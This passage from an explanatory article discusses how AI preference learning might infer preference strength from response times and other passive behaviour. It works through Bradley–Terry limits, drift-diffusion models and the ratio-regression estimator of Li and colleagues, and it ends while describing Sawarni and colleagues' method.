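# Inferring human preferences from response time, gaze and other passive behaviour for AI value learning

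## What can a choice between two options tell a machine, and what does it leave out?

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they choose. Developers of chatbots, recommender systems and robots rely on it because nobody can write a formula for a good answer, but almost anyone can choose between two answers. The standard data are these choices, which show the option a person preferred but very little about how strongly they preferred it. Some researchers now try to infer that strength from behaviour that people produce anyway while choosing, such as how long they take, where they look and what they do with the mouse.

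### From a comparison to a trained chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. Answer A gives three or four days and adds a warning to cool the rice quickly. Answer B gives two weeks. An annotator, a person whose comparisons are used as training data, picks A.

Training on that choice assumes that the annotator has a reward function (economists call it utility), which scores every outcome by how much they prefer it. Nobody can observe this function, so developers approximate it with a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual method at length. Developers take a language model, add a small output layer that returns a single number, and adjust the model until the chosen answers in the dataset tend to score above the rejected ones.

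Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and fit the reward model. Finally, the language model writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The rice comparison should therefore improve answers about rice, and perhaps about leftover chicken too. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in what developers call post-training, alongside newer methods that reward a model for solving problems with checkable answers.

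Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the language model on the comparisons themselves. For each pair it minimises a loss, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, write in this form:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(A)$ is the probability that the model being trained writes answer A, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$ is the same probability for a frozen earlier copy, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from B to A.

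### The Bradley–Terry model and its flat top

Both methods lean on one formula, the Bradley–Terry model. It ties the chance of choosing A to the difference in reward between A and B:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

A person's preference strength is the difference $r_A - r_B$ for that person. At a strength of 0, the person picks A 50% of the time. This rises to 73% at a strength of 1, 88% at 2, 98.2% at 4 and 99.97% at 8.

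When a preference is strong, choices reveal little about how strong it is. Doubling the preference strength from 4 to 8 raises the probability $P$ of choosing answer A by less than two percentage points. If 100 annotators each had a strength of 4, about two of them would dissent on average, and one time in six nobody would. A unanimous vote for A could therefore reflect either a solid preference or an overwhelming one. The statistical information a single choice gives about the strength is proportional to $P(1-P)$, which falls from 0.25 at indifference to 0.018 at a strength of 4 and 0.0003 at 8. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) derives the same decay and illustrates it with an online shop. Customers skip most of the products they see, so the shop collects thousands of near-identical "skip" decisions and can hardly tell mild indifference from dislike.

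A second problem would remain even with unlimited data. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) describes two hypothetical pairs of answers. The answers in the first pair are identical except for an obvious spelling error. In the second pair, one answer gives sound health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Annotators would choose the better answer nearly 100% of the time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model would assign both improvements the same very large strength.

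The general name for this kind of failure is a lack of identifiability. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. Let "noise" stand for how much a person's verdict wobbles from one occasion to the next, and compare two people:

- Reward difference 2, noise 1: the person picks A with probability $\sigma(2/1)$ = 88%.
- Reward difference 6, noise 3: the person picks A with probability $\sigma(6/3)$ = 88%.

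More choices between A and B would never distinguish these two people. The Bradley–Terry model avoids the problem by setting the noise to 1 for every person and question, but then a tiny difference in reward with almost no noise looks like a large difference, as with the spelling error. The choices don't determine the zero point of the scale either, since adding 100 to both rewards leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. This is harmless, and statisticians simply pick a zero. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026), for example, makes all the scores sum to zero.

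Real datasets provide even less information about how strongly people prefer one option to another. Whitfill and Slocum point out that these datasets typically contain one comparison per pair, so preference strength can't be estimated from how often people choose each option. Anything a reward model encodes about strength comes from other, similar pairs.

### Why strength matters

A ranking of outcomes is enough for a system that only has to pick the better of two certain outcomes, but not for one that has to weigh risks. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) give the standard example in *ResponseRank*: an AI system must choose between a safe action with a mediocre result and a risky one that usually turns out well but occasionally ends in catastrophe. To use invented numbers, suppose the risky action succeeds nine times in ten, the catastrophe scores −50 and the mediocre result scores 5.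 If success scores 6, the risky action averages 0.4 and the system should choose the safe one. If success scores 20, the risky action averages 13 and the system should choose it instead. The three outcomes rank in the same order in both cases, so the ranking alone can't determine which action is better.

Knowing how strongly a person prefers one option to another also helps a reward model rank pairs that nobody has compared. Kaufmann and colleagues note that if a person strongly prefers A to C and only weakly prefers A to B, they must prefer B to C. The two choices alone, without their strengths, don't show which of B and C the person prefers.

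Counting choices between two options gives each choice equal weight, however much is at stake. Suppose one candidate model fixes a dangerous medical error on one question, while its rival improves the wording on two others. The rival wins two comparisons to one. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method limited to such rankings can always select the model its developer would most prefer, because the same rankings fit developers with opposite priorities. Methods built on Bradley–Terry avoid this limit only to the extent that choice frequencies measure importance, which the spelling example puts in doubt. Training involves trade-offs between comparisons even if developers ignore them. When Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run, the average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended up worse than they had started.

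Counting choices also ignores strength of preference when the choices come from different people. Suppose two users slightly enjoy a chatbot that jokes, while a third, who has a weak immune system, badly needs blunt warnings about old rice. Counting votes favours the jokes, though weighing strengths would favour the warnings. Weighing strengths requires a common unit, which Whitfill and Slocum create by dividing each annotator's figures by that annotator's own standard deviation. The unit makes no difference for a single person, but across people the division treats everyone as caring equally overall. That may be fair, but comparison data could never confirm that people do care equally.

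### Asking people how strongly they prefer something

Annotators can be asked how strong their preference is, by rating each answer from 1 to 5, dragging a slider, or grading the comparison itself. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a public dataset, uses the grades "slightly better", "better" and "much better" in each direction and allows no ties. The instructions for its successor, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reserve "much better" for cases such as one fully correct answer against one with a major mistake, which would cover the rice example. They also assign "much better" to major differences in readability and formatting, so a dangerous error and poor formatting can receive the same grade.

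Whitfill and Slocum asked annotators how much they would hypothetically pay to get the better of two answers, with five annotators for each of more than 25,000 pairs. A model that they trained on these amounts predicted unseen amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The comparison somewhat favoured the first model, since only that model had been trained on the kind of number it had to predict. Still, the result would be unlikely if the amounts were mere noise.

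Grading takes extra effort. The annotators in that project reported spending a modest 6–10% or so longer per pair, and *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* also notes more complicated interfaces and a heavier mental load. The grades can also be unreliable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 34 of the 46 cases they had first marked "much better" (74%), and in 17 of the 29 they had marked "slightly better" (59%). With counts this small, the gap between the two rates could be due to chance. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) ran a much larger check on the HelpSteer3 data and found that strong verdicts from some annotators predicted another annotator's side only 3.65 percentage points more often than weak verdicts did. Even that small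 gain is ambiguous, because a strong verdict could reflect a bigger difference in reward or just less noise. In HelpSteer2, position bias (favouring an answer because of where it appears on the screen) was especially high among the "slightly better" verdicts.

Perhaps for these reasons, the most common practice, according to Lambert, is to reduce graded comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. Meta's Llama 2 was an exception. Its reward model had to separate two answers by a wider margin when annotators reported a stronger preference. Meta dropped the margin in Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains at larger scale. This is evidence against training on preference strength, though it may count more against coarse and noisy grades than against strength itself.

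### How few people leave feedback at all

Unlike paid annotators, who answer every question, ordinary users rarely give feedback. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. The developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of roughly 36,000 conversation turns, or 0.6%. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found heart reactions on about 0.1% of messages from Meta's chatbot. Wang and colleagues cite a looser figure from an outside source, that 1–3% of users are willing to give feedback.

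The few users who respond are not typical either. They tend to press a feedback button when an answer delights them or, far more often, when something goes wrong. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, cite a deployed system whose raw ratings implied that 34% of answers were satisfactory. The corrected estimate was 83%.

Correcting the ratings for who chooses to vote raises the identifiability problem again, because different levels of satisfaction can produce the same counts. Suppose 1% of conversations end in a thumbs-up and 1% in a thumbs-down. Half the users could be satisfied, with 2% of all users voting, or 90% could be satisfied, with about 1% of them voting and 10% of the dissatisfied users voting. In simulations with known quality scores, Morandi and Viswanathan found that statistical models without outside information about voting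 habits missed the true quality by 22 to 33 percentage points. Rough prior knowledge of those habits cut the error to between 4 and 13 points.

### Signals that nobody has to ask for

Implicit signals are behaviour that a system records without asking for it, and the idea of learning from them has two separate origins. Psychologists have long timed people's choices and found that people answer faster when their preferences are strong. They explain this with models such as the drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence builds up until it triggers a decision. Engineers started with clicks. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) traces the practice to work on recommender systems in 1998 and on search engines in 2002, where the results that people clicked served as training data for ranking. Chatbots produce fewer clicks to learn from, because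 they offer few links and users seldom follow them. *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) adds that a user who has found what they wanted may simply leave without giving any positive signal.

Researchers have therefore turned to other traces, and the table lists the main candidates.

| What the system records | What researchers take it to indicate | Equipment |
|---|---|---|
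| Response time, from the display of a question to the answer | A fast answer means a strong preference | A clock in the software |
| Gaze: where the eyes rest, and for how long | People spend more time on the answer they like and read further into it | A webcam with calibration, or a dedicated eye-tracker |
| Mouse position and scrolling | Which part of an answer the person is reading | An ordinary browser |
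| Clicks, skipped results and time on a page | Relevance or interest | Server logs |
| Copying an answer | Approval | Logging in the app |
| Wording of the next message | Satisfaction or frustration with the last answer | Chat logs and a program that classifies tone |

Nam and colleagues found a positive or negative tone in about 8% of all turns, more than 13 times the rate of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Seven in eight of the turns with a detected tone were negative. The automatic tone labels matched human judgment 75% of the time.

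Each entry in the middle column is a hypothesis about why people behave as they do, and any of them can be wrong. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) names two obstacles to learning from copying, which looks like the safest signal, and from similar actions. The data contain no definite negatives, because a person who did not copy an answer may still have liked it, and some answers are more likely than others to attract a reaction whatever their quality. Every comparison already generates a response time, so recording it takes no extra effort from the annotator. But, as Kaufmann and colleagues stress, some people are slow at everything and some texts are slow to read. They expect the link between speed and strength of preference to hold mainly within similar conditions, such as one annotator's answers to questions of similar difficulty.

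## Why do people answer faster when they prefer one option strongly?

According to the drift-diffusion model, people with a strong preference answer faster because nearly all the evidence they gather about the two options points the same way, so they soon have enough to decide. If the options are almost equally good, the evidence points both ways and the decision takes longer. The model gives formulas for both the choice and the time it takes, so researchers can estimate the strength of a preference from observed response times.

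### Evidence, drift and boundaries

When the annotator compares two answers about cooked rice, they spend part of their response time reading the answers and pressing a key. This is the non-decision time, which the simplest version of the model treats as constant for each person. The rest is the decision time, during which the annotator weighs one answer against the other.

The model represents this weighing as a running tally that starts at zero. Considerations in favour of answer A push the tally up, and considerations in favour of answer B push it down. After a decision time of $t$ the tally stands at

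$$E(t) = vt + W(t)$$

The drift $v$ is the average rate at which evidence accumulates. In the model, it is proportional to preference strength, and it is positive if the annotator prefers A and negative if they prefer B. The second term, $W(t)$, is random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of $t$. It represents anything that varies from moment to moment, such as which sentence the annotator is thinking about.

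The annotator decides when the tally first touches one of two boundaries, choosing A at $+a$ and B at $-a$. A more cautious annotator has a higher boundary and needs more evidence, so they answer more slowly but also more consistently. Because of the noise, the tally sometimes reaches the wrong boundary and the annotator picks the answer they like less. This happens less often as the drift gets stronger.

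Setting the variance of the noise to 1 per unit of time is only a choice of scale. If the drift, the boundary and the standard deviation of the noise all doubled, every choice and decision time would stay the same.

### What the model predicts for choices and times

Fudenberg, Strack and Strzalecki (2018), in *Speed, Accuracy, and the Optimal Timing of Choices*, show how the choice probability follows from the shape of the noise. Suppose the annotator decides at time $t$, so the tally must be at either $+a$ or $-a$. At that time the tally has a normal distribution with mean $vt$ and variance $t$, which gives the odds of $+a$ against $-a$:

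$$\frac{e^{-(a-vt)^2/2t}}{e^{-(a+vt)^2/2t}} = e^{2av}$$

(The tally must also have stayed between the boundaries until then, but by symmetry this affects both sides of the ratio equally.) The time $t$ cancels out. The odds are therefore $e^{2av}$ however long the decision took, and the probability of choosing the first option is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}$$

The mean decision time is

$$\text{mean time} = \frac{a \tanh(av)}{v}$$

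or $a^2$ when the drift is zero. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1 that has already reached 0.96 at an input of 2. For a strong preference the mean time is therefore close to $a/v$, the time it takes to cover a distance $a$ at speed $v$, and doubling the drift halves it. With no preference at all, only noise can carry the tally to a boundary.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* points out that if we ignore response times, the remaining formula for $P$ is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward difference of $2av$. The drift-diffusion model therefore agrees with the standard assumption about choices and also predicts response times. The table gives its predictions for a boundary of 1.

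| Drift | Bradley–Terry strength | Chance of choosing the first option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 8 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Choices are most informative about weak preferences, and response times about strong ones. When the drift rises from 0 to 0.5, the choice rate rises by 23 percentage points, while the mean time falls by only 8%. When the drift rises from 2 to 4, the choice rate barely changes, but the mean time falls by almost half.

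Individual times vary a lot, however. Under the same model, the standard deviation of the decision time is 0.32 at a drift of 2 and 0.12 at a drift of 4, so a single answer after 0.25 units of time could easily come from either drift. Averaging helps, because with 100 answers at each drift, the gap between the two average times would be roughly seven times its standard error.

### Dividing the average choice by the average time

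A simple identity recovers the strength of a preference from both kinds of data. Score each choice as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. The mean choice is then $P - (1-P)$, which equals $\tanh(av)$. Dividing it by the mean decision time removes the tanh:

$$\frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean decision time}} = \frac{\tanh(av)}{a\tanh(av)/v} = \frac{v}{a}$$

At a drift of 2, the mean choice is 0.964 and the mean time is 0.482, so the ratio of choice to time is 2. At a drift of 4, the mean choice is 0.9993 and the mean time is 0.2498, so the ratio is 4.

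The identity comes from calculating in two ways the tally's average position when the person answers. The tally climbs at an average rate of $v$ until the person answers, so its average position is $v$ times the mean decision time. The person answers when the tally reaches one of the boundaries, so its average position is also $a$ times the mean choice. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives the identity, which is the starting point for a fast estimator of reward functions.

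The ratio measures drift relative to caution, and this matters when comparing people. Imagine two annotators with the same drift of 2, one with a boundary of 1 and the other with a boundary of 2:

- The first picks the better answer 98.2% of the time and takes 0.48 on average. The choices alone imply a Bradley–Terry strength of 4, and the identity gives 2.
- The second picks the better answer 99.97% of the time and takes 1.00 on average. The choices alone imply a strength of 8, and the identity gives 1.

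Both annotators' preferences are equally strong, but the cautious annotator's looks twice as strong as the other's when estimated from choices and half as strong when estimated from the identity. Multiplying the two estimates corrects this by cancelling $a$. Half the Bradley–Terry strength is $av$ and the identity gives $v/a$, so their product is $v^2$, which is 4 for both annotators. The problem doesn't arise for a single person with a steady boundary, because dividing every drift by the same $a$ preserves the order and proportions of their preferences.

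The identity also requires decision times, but a computer records response times, which include non-decision time. Suppose the non-decision time is 0.3 and a researcher forgets to subtract it. The ratios for drifts of 2 and 4 are then about 1.2 and 1.8, so a preference that is twice as strong appears only about one and a half times as strong. The distortion could be far worse for long texts, where most of the response time may be reading.

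### From memory tests to preferences

Fudenberg and colleagues trace the mathematics to Abraham Wald, who studied in 1947 how a statistician should decide when to stop collecting data and accept one of two hypotheses. Psychologists took up the idea in the 1960s.

In *A Theory of Memory Retrieval* (1978), Ratcliff modelled recognition memory as a diffusion process. In a typical experiment, people memorise a list of words and then decide whether a test word was on it. Ratcliff compared the test word to a ringing tuning fork, which makes other forks of a similar pitch vibrate. The better the test word matches an item in memory, the faster the evidence moves towards "match". A very poor match moves it quickly towards "non-match", and an intermediate match moves it slowly. Ratcliff used the model to account for error rates and for the mean and distribution of response times in several kinds of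 memory experiment.

The same pattern appears in perception. Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy*, describe how people judge a strong visual stimulus quickly and accurately. In these tasks the experimenter controls the strength of the evidence and knows the right answer, which makes the model much easier to test than for preferences. Ratcliff and McKoon (2008), in *The Diffusion Decision Model*, review three experiments that manipulate different components of the process. In the 1980s, Jerome Busemeyer applied models of this family to economic choices, replacing the stimulus with the difference in how much a person values the options.

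Ratcliff's full model has seven parameters, partly because it lets the drift, the starting point and the non-decision time vary from one trial to the next. Fitting it takes a lot of data, including enough mistakes to estimate how long they take. The EZ-diffusion model, a simplification from 2007, drops the variation between trials and starts the tally halfway between the boundaries, leaving three unknowns. The share of correct answers and the variance of the response times give the drift and the boundary, and the mean response time then gives the non-decision time. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* uses a version of EZ-diffusion in which the drift equals the difference in reward.

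Because of this simplification, the EZ-diffusion formulas underestimated the average drift in simulations of people whose drift varied a great deal between trials. The error was largest when the average drift was strong, and more data didn't fix it. An annotator's view of the same pair may well vary in this way from one day to the next.

### When is it worth thinking longer?

So far we have taken each person's boundary as given. Fudenberg and colleagues ask where a sensible person would set it, given that thinking longer improves the choice but takes time. In their model, a person doesn't know the value of either option, learns about both from noisy signals, and loses the same amount of utility for every moment of thought.

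The best boundary depends on what the person knows at the start. Suppose they know that one option is better by a certain amount, but not which one. If the tally is still near zero after a long time, they face the same problem as at the beginning and should demand just as much evidence, so a constant boundary is best. This assumption is strange for preference learning, however, because it means the person knows how strong their preference is before they know which option they prefer.

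If the person doesn't know how much better one option is, a tally still near zero after a long time suggests that the options are about equally good. A wrong choice would then matter little, so the person should require less evidence as time passes. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that the best boundary eventually shrinks to zero, roughly in proportion to $1/t$.

When a person faces the same pair repeatedly, a constant boundary implies that they are just as likely to pick the better option when they answer slowly as when they answer fast, because time cancels out of the odds, whereas a falling boundary implies that their slow answers are worse. But across a mixture of easy and hard pairs, slow answers should be less reliable under either model, because most of them come from the hard pairs.

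Fudenberg and colleagues tested this on existing data from 39 people who had fasted for three hours and then each made 100 choices between snacks. The participants had rated the snacks beforehand, and the difference in ratings served as the drift. For 36 of the 39, a falling boundary fitted significantly better than a constant one. The direct evidence was weaker, and only 12 people were significantly faster when they picked the snack they had rated higher, though nobody was significantly slower. People rarely picked the lower-rated snack, which may be why so many individual comparisons were inconclusive.

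Bhui (2019), in *Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making*, removed the doubt about ratings by paying people according to what they saw. Twenty-three students at Caltech watched dots drifting left and right among randomly moving ones, chose a direction, and earned money for every dot drifting in the direction they chose. A falling boundary fitted 21 of them better than a constant one. The constant boundary predicted average response times and accuracy about as well, and its errors were mostly overestimates of the longest times.

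That is fairly favourable to the identity, which uses only averages. But if a person's boundary does fall, they decide with less evidence when their preference is weak than when it is strong, and dividing by a single $a$ will tend to understate how much stronger the strong preferences are.

The theory is also a reason not to compare response times across different kinds of question. Fudenberg and colleagues expect a person to spend longer choosing between two houses than between two lunches, even if the difference in value is the same. House values vary more, so there is more to gain from finding out which is better. A slow answer about houses and a fast one about lunch could therefore reflect equally strong preferences.

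Optimality alone doesn't determine the boundary's shape, though. Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that any boundary is optimal if the penalty for each further second of thinking changes over time in the right way. The prediction that the boundary falls to zero assumes a constant penalty, which is plausible for a few seconds in a laboratory but less so for an annotator with a daily quota.

### Inferring strength from real response times

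In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) tested whether preference strength can still be detected in real response times, which also vary with reading speed, habit and attention. They used experiments on gambling, waiting for money and sharing money with a stranger, with 30 to 61 participants each. From each person's full set of choices they estimated one or more numbers, such as how patient the person was, and then tried to recover these numbers from response times. In all the experiments, people were slowest when, according to these estimates, the options were equally attractive to them.

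The first test used a single question. Sixty-one people could accept or decline a coin flip that would win them $12 or lose them $7.50. Someone who weighs losses 1.6 times as heavily as gains would be indifferent. Forty-four people declined, and whether they disliked losses mildly or intensely could not be told from their choices alone. But those who declined faster tended to be more averse to losses over all 30 questions, with a rank correlation of 0.43 (a perfect match would be 1). The correlation was about the same among the 17 who accepted, but with so few people it could have been chance.

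Konovalov and Krajbich next took questions on which most people agreed and kept only the people who had given the popular answer. A reward model trained on unanimous votes is in the same situation. Ranking people by their median response time on 4 to 10 of these questions produced an order that correlated with the preference estimates from the full set of choices, at between 0.50 and 0.84. Only 19 to 26 people remained in each group, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result held for all four preferences measured.

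They then left out the choices and used only the response times. A response time alone doesn't show which option someone prefers, since a very patient person and a very impatient one may both find a question easy. A second question can resolve this. Suppose Anne and Bob each take 5 seconds to choose between $25 today and $40 in two weeks. When the later payment rises to $50, Anne takes 6 seconds and Bob takes 4. The change made the decision harder for Anne and easier for Bob, so Anne was probably leaning towards the $25 and Bob towards the later payment.

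With many questions instead of two, the drift-diffusion model recovered people's preferences from response times alone, with correlations of 0.36 to 0.57. Konovalov and Krajbich got higher correlations, 0.44 to 0.71, with a much simpler method. They took the slowest tenth of each person's answers, calculated the preference that would make the person indifferent on each of those questions, and averaged the results. This works because a fast answer can occur at any strength of preference, but a very slow one almost always means the person is nearly indifferent. The drift-diffusion model has more parameters, and estimating them normally requires data on choices as well as times. When Konovalov and Krajbich let the boundary, the non-decision time and the scale of the drift differ between people, the estimates reached the limit of the permitted range for 16 of the 39 people in the waiting task.

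A weakness of these tests is that their benchmark for a person's preference is itself estimated from that person's choices. Choice reversals are a more direct check. In two of the experiments, people faced every question twice, and they were more likely to reverse their choice after a slow answer. In the gambling task, the median time was 2.36 seconds for choices that people later reversed and 1.40 seconds for those they repeated. In the waiting task, the medians were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds.

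Slow answers remained less stable even after Konovalov and Krajbich allowed for the estimated difference in value between the options. The simplest drift-diffusion model predicts no link between speed and stability for a given pair of options. Konovalov and Krajbich suggest that the drift varies between occasions, or that people start out leaning towards their usual kind of choice and need longer to go against it. A decision boundary that falls over time would have a similar effect. Under any of these explanations, response time can help show how firm a particular answer was, beyond what the average preference behind it shows.

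Predicting new choices is closer to what a reward model has to do. *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times* (Clithero, 2018) compared the drift-diffusion model with a logistic model that used only choices. In two experiments, the drift-diffusion model was better at predicting choices that neither model had been fitted to, and it could also predict how long people would take. The basic drift-diffusion model implies the same logistic curve for choices, so its advantage probably came from the information in the response times.

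Clithero, in *Using a neuroeconomic model of the decision process improves out-of-sample predictions*, reports that predictions improved substantially when the options differed moderately in value, but only slightly when they were very similar or very different. There is little room to improve at either extreme, because nobody can predict a choice between equally good options much better than a coin flip, and when one option is far better, even a rough estimate of the preference gives the right prediction. Response times are therefore most useful for moderate preferences if a system only has to predict which option a person will pick, even though the table above shows that they separate strong preferences best.

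Konovalov and Krajbich studied decisions that took only one to three seconds on average, and they caution that their results may not extend to slower, more complex ones. An annotator comparing two pages of medical advice is making one of these slower decisions.

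## How are response times used to estimate a reward function?

If a person answers the same question many times, their mean choice divided by their mean decision time measures how strong that preference is. A reward function also has to score options that nobody has compared, so researchers need a way to combine answers about many different pairs. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, by Shen Li and colleagues, does this with a linear regression. Later estimators use the same relationship between choices, decision times and preference strength but don't require people to answer each pair repeatedly, and some also work when the reward function is a neural network.

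### A regression on ratios

Li and colleagues describe each option by a list of numbers, its features. For a chatbot's answer these might be accuracy and length. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the features, so the task is to find the weights $\theta$. If $x$ is the difference in features between two options, the drift is $x^\top\theta$, and the identity becomes

$$x^\top \frac{\theta}{a} = \frac{\text{mean choice}}{\text{mean decision time}}$$

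Suppose one answer is one unit more accurate than another and otherwise identical, and an annotator's ratio for that pair is 2. In a second pair, one answer is one unit more accurate and one unit longer, and the ratio is 1.5. Accuracy then has a weight of 2 and length a weight of −0.5, and these weights can be used to score answers that the annotator has never compared.

With more pairs than weights, the ratios won't agree exactly because of noise. Ordinary least squares finds the best compromise:

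$$\hat\theta = \left(\sum_x n_x\, x x^\top\right)^{-1} \sum_x n_x\, x\, \frac{\bar c_x}{\bar t_x}$$

Here $n_x$ is the number of times the person answered pair $x$, and $\bar c_x$ and $\bar t_x$ are their average choice and average decision time for it. The result estimates $\theta/a$, which ranks the options in the same order as $\theta$.

The usual alternative is a logistic regression on the choices alone, which estimates $2a\theta$. Both calculations are fast. The standard ways of fitting a full drift-diffusion model are much slower, and Li and colleagues consider them impractical for a system that must choose its next question while the user waits.

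### How much each answer is worth

Li and colleagues compare the two regressions by the weight that a pair receives in the formula for the estimate's variance. A larger weight means that each answer carries more information. For logistic regression, the weight is $a^2$ times the variance of the choice. For a single pair, the weight with response times is simply the mean decision time. With a boundary of 1, the formulas give these values:

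| Drift | Weight, choices only | Weight, choices and times | Answers needed with choices only, per answer with times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.071 | 0.48 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.0013 | 0.25 | 186 |

Response times add nothing when a person is indifferent, and they make an enormous difference when a preference is strong.

A slower answer gives more information about the drift, even though a fast answer is a sign of a strong preference. The drift is the average speed of a noisy process, and a longer run gives a more precise estimate of that speed. Each second of decision time adds the same amount of information at any preference strength, so easy questions give less information per answer only because people answer them sooner.

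The guarantee is weaker for a regression on several pairs. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the variance, and the bound assigns every pair the weight of the pair with the shortest mean response time. A single very easy pair can therefore loosen the guarantee for all the others.

A system that uses only choices could concentrate on close calls, where choices are informative. Li and colleagues see two drawbacks to this approach. People take longer over close calls, so fewer fit into a session, and it isn't known in advance which pairs are close.

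### Searching for the best option against the clock

A recommender system may not need the whole reward function. It may only have to find the option a person likes best before they lose patience. This is a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine: a learner has to find the best of several options by trying them out. Bandit algorithms usually have a budget of questions. Li and colleagues set a budget of seconds instead and adapt an existing elimination algorithm:

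1. Divide the total time equally between several rounds, and hold back a few seconds of each in case the last answer is slow.
2. Calculate how often to ask about each pair in order to minimise the largest uncertainty about the difference between any two remaining options.
3. Draw pairs at random with those frequencies until the round's time runs out.
4. Estimate the weights, score the remaining options, and drop the low scorers. Repeat until one option is left.

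Suppose an algorithm has 150 seconds to narrow 17 snacks down to one. With the settings Li and colleagues chose for their estimator on this problem, it asks questions for about 65 seconds, keeps three snacks, asks for another 65 seconds and keeps one. People answer questions with an obvious answer quickly, so these questions take up little of the available time. A learner that uses only choices gains little from them, but the regression on ratios can use them.

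### Tests on simulated people

Li and colleagues first tried their estimator on invented problems with ten options and five features. The system asked a simulated person 50 questions, then guessed the best option. As the researchers scaled up all the rewards, the choice-only regression at first made fewer mistakes because the gaps between the options grew, but then made more because the person gave nearly the same answer every time a question was repeated. The regression on ratios made fewer mistakes at every scale, and its advantage was largest when preferences were strong.

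They then turned to three existing human datasets:

- 42 people chose between gambles, each of which gave them one of two foods with equal probability.
- 31 people said yes or no to each of 17 snacks compared with a fixed reference snack, ten times per snack.
- 39 people chose between pairs of snacks.

The recorded choices and times were used only to fit a drift-diffusion model to each person. The fitted models then generated all the answers in the experiment, with 300 simulated runs per person for each method and time budget. Using decision times consistently made picking the wrong option less likely.

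The estimator relies on the same model that generated the answers, so this result shows how useful response times are if people behave as the model predicts, but not whether they do. For example, the simulation gave all 39 snack choosers a constant boundary, although Fudenberg and colleagues found that a falling boundary usually fitted these people's data better. The food gambles have a similar problem. Hellmann and Pachur, in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, note that the model's fit to data on risky choices has received little scrutiny, and they assembled 14 datasets with 1,388 people to test its predictions of response times.

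The simulations also compared the regression with two older formulas, both of which require the logarithm of the odds of each choice. This logarithm is infinite when a person always chooses the same option, so users of these formulas replace a share of 100% with $1 - 1/(2n)$, where $n$ is the number of answers. After ten unanimous answers the share becomes 95%, which corresponds to a Bradley–Terry strength of 2.9 even if the true strength is 8. Both formulas, including the one that also uses decision times, performed less consistently than the regression on ratios.

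Li and colleagues assume that the system knows each person's non-decision time, but their results hardly changed when they left it in the recorded times. The average non-decision time ranged from 0.37 seconds in the yes-or-no task to 0.75 seconds for the gambles. Leaving it in understates strong preferences, but the ratio still rises with preference strength, so the best option usually still ranks first. A system that has to weigh risks also needs the relative strengths of preferences, which this test didn't measure.

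### Pairs that people see only once

The regression on ratios requires an average choice and an average time for every pair. With one comparison per pair, as in most chatbot datasets, the only ratio available is the choice (plus or minus one) divided by a single decision time. Averaging these ratios gives a biased estimate, however much data there is, because a few very fast answers produce huge values. Under the drift-diffusion model with a boundary of 1, the average is about 2.9 when the true ratio is 2, and about 5.0 when it is 4.

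Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, developed a method for such datasets that also works with neural networks. Let $X$ be a pair of options, $Y$ the choice (+1 or −1), $T$ the decision time and $r(X)$ the difference in reward. Let $t(X)$ be the mean decision time for the pair, as predicted by a separate model trained on all the recorded times. If the boundary is 1, the mean choice equals $r(X)\,t(X)$, which suggests looking for the reward function that minimises the average of

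$$\big(Y - r(X)\,t(X)\big)^2$$

Sawarni and colleagues call this loss naive because any error in the predicted time causes an error in the estimated reward. If $t(X)$ is 20% too high, $r(X)$ must be about 17% too low to keep their product correct. Decision time is also hard to predict accurately. Even when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the mean decision time is a nonlinear function of them that peaks when the person is indifferent and falls gradually on either side.

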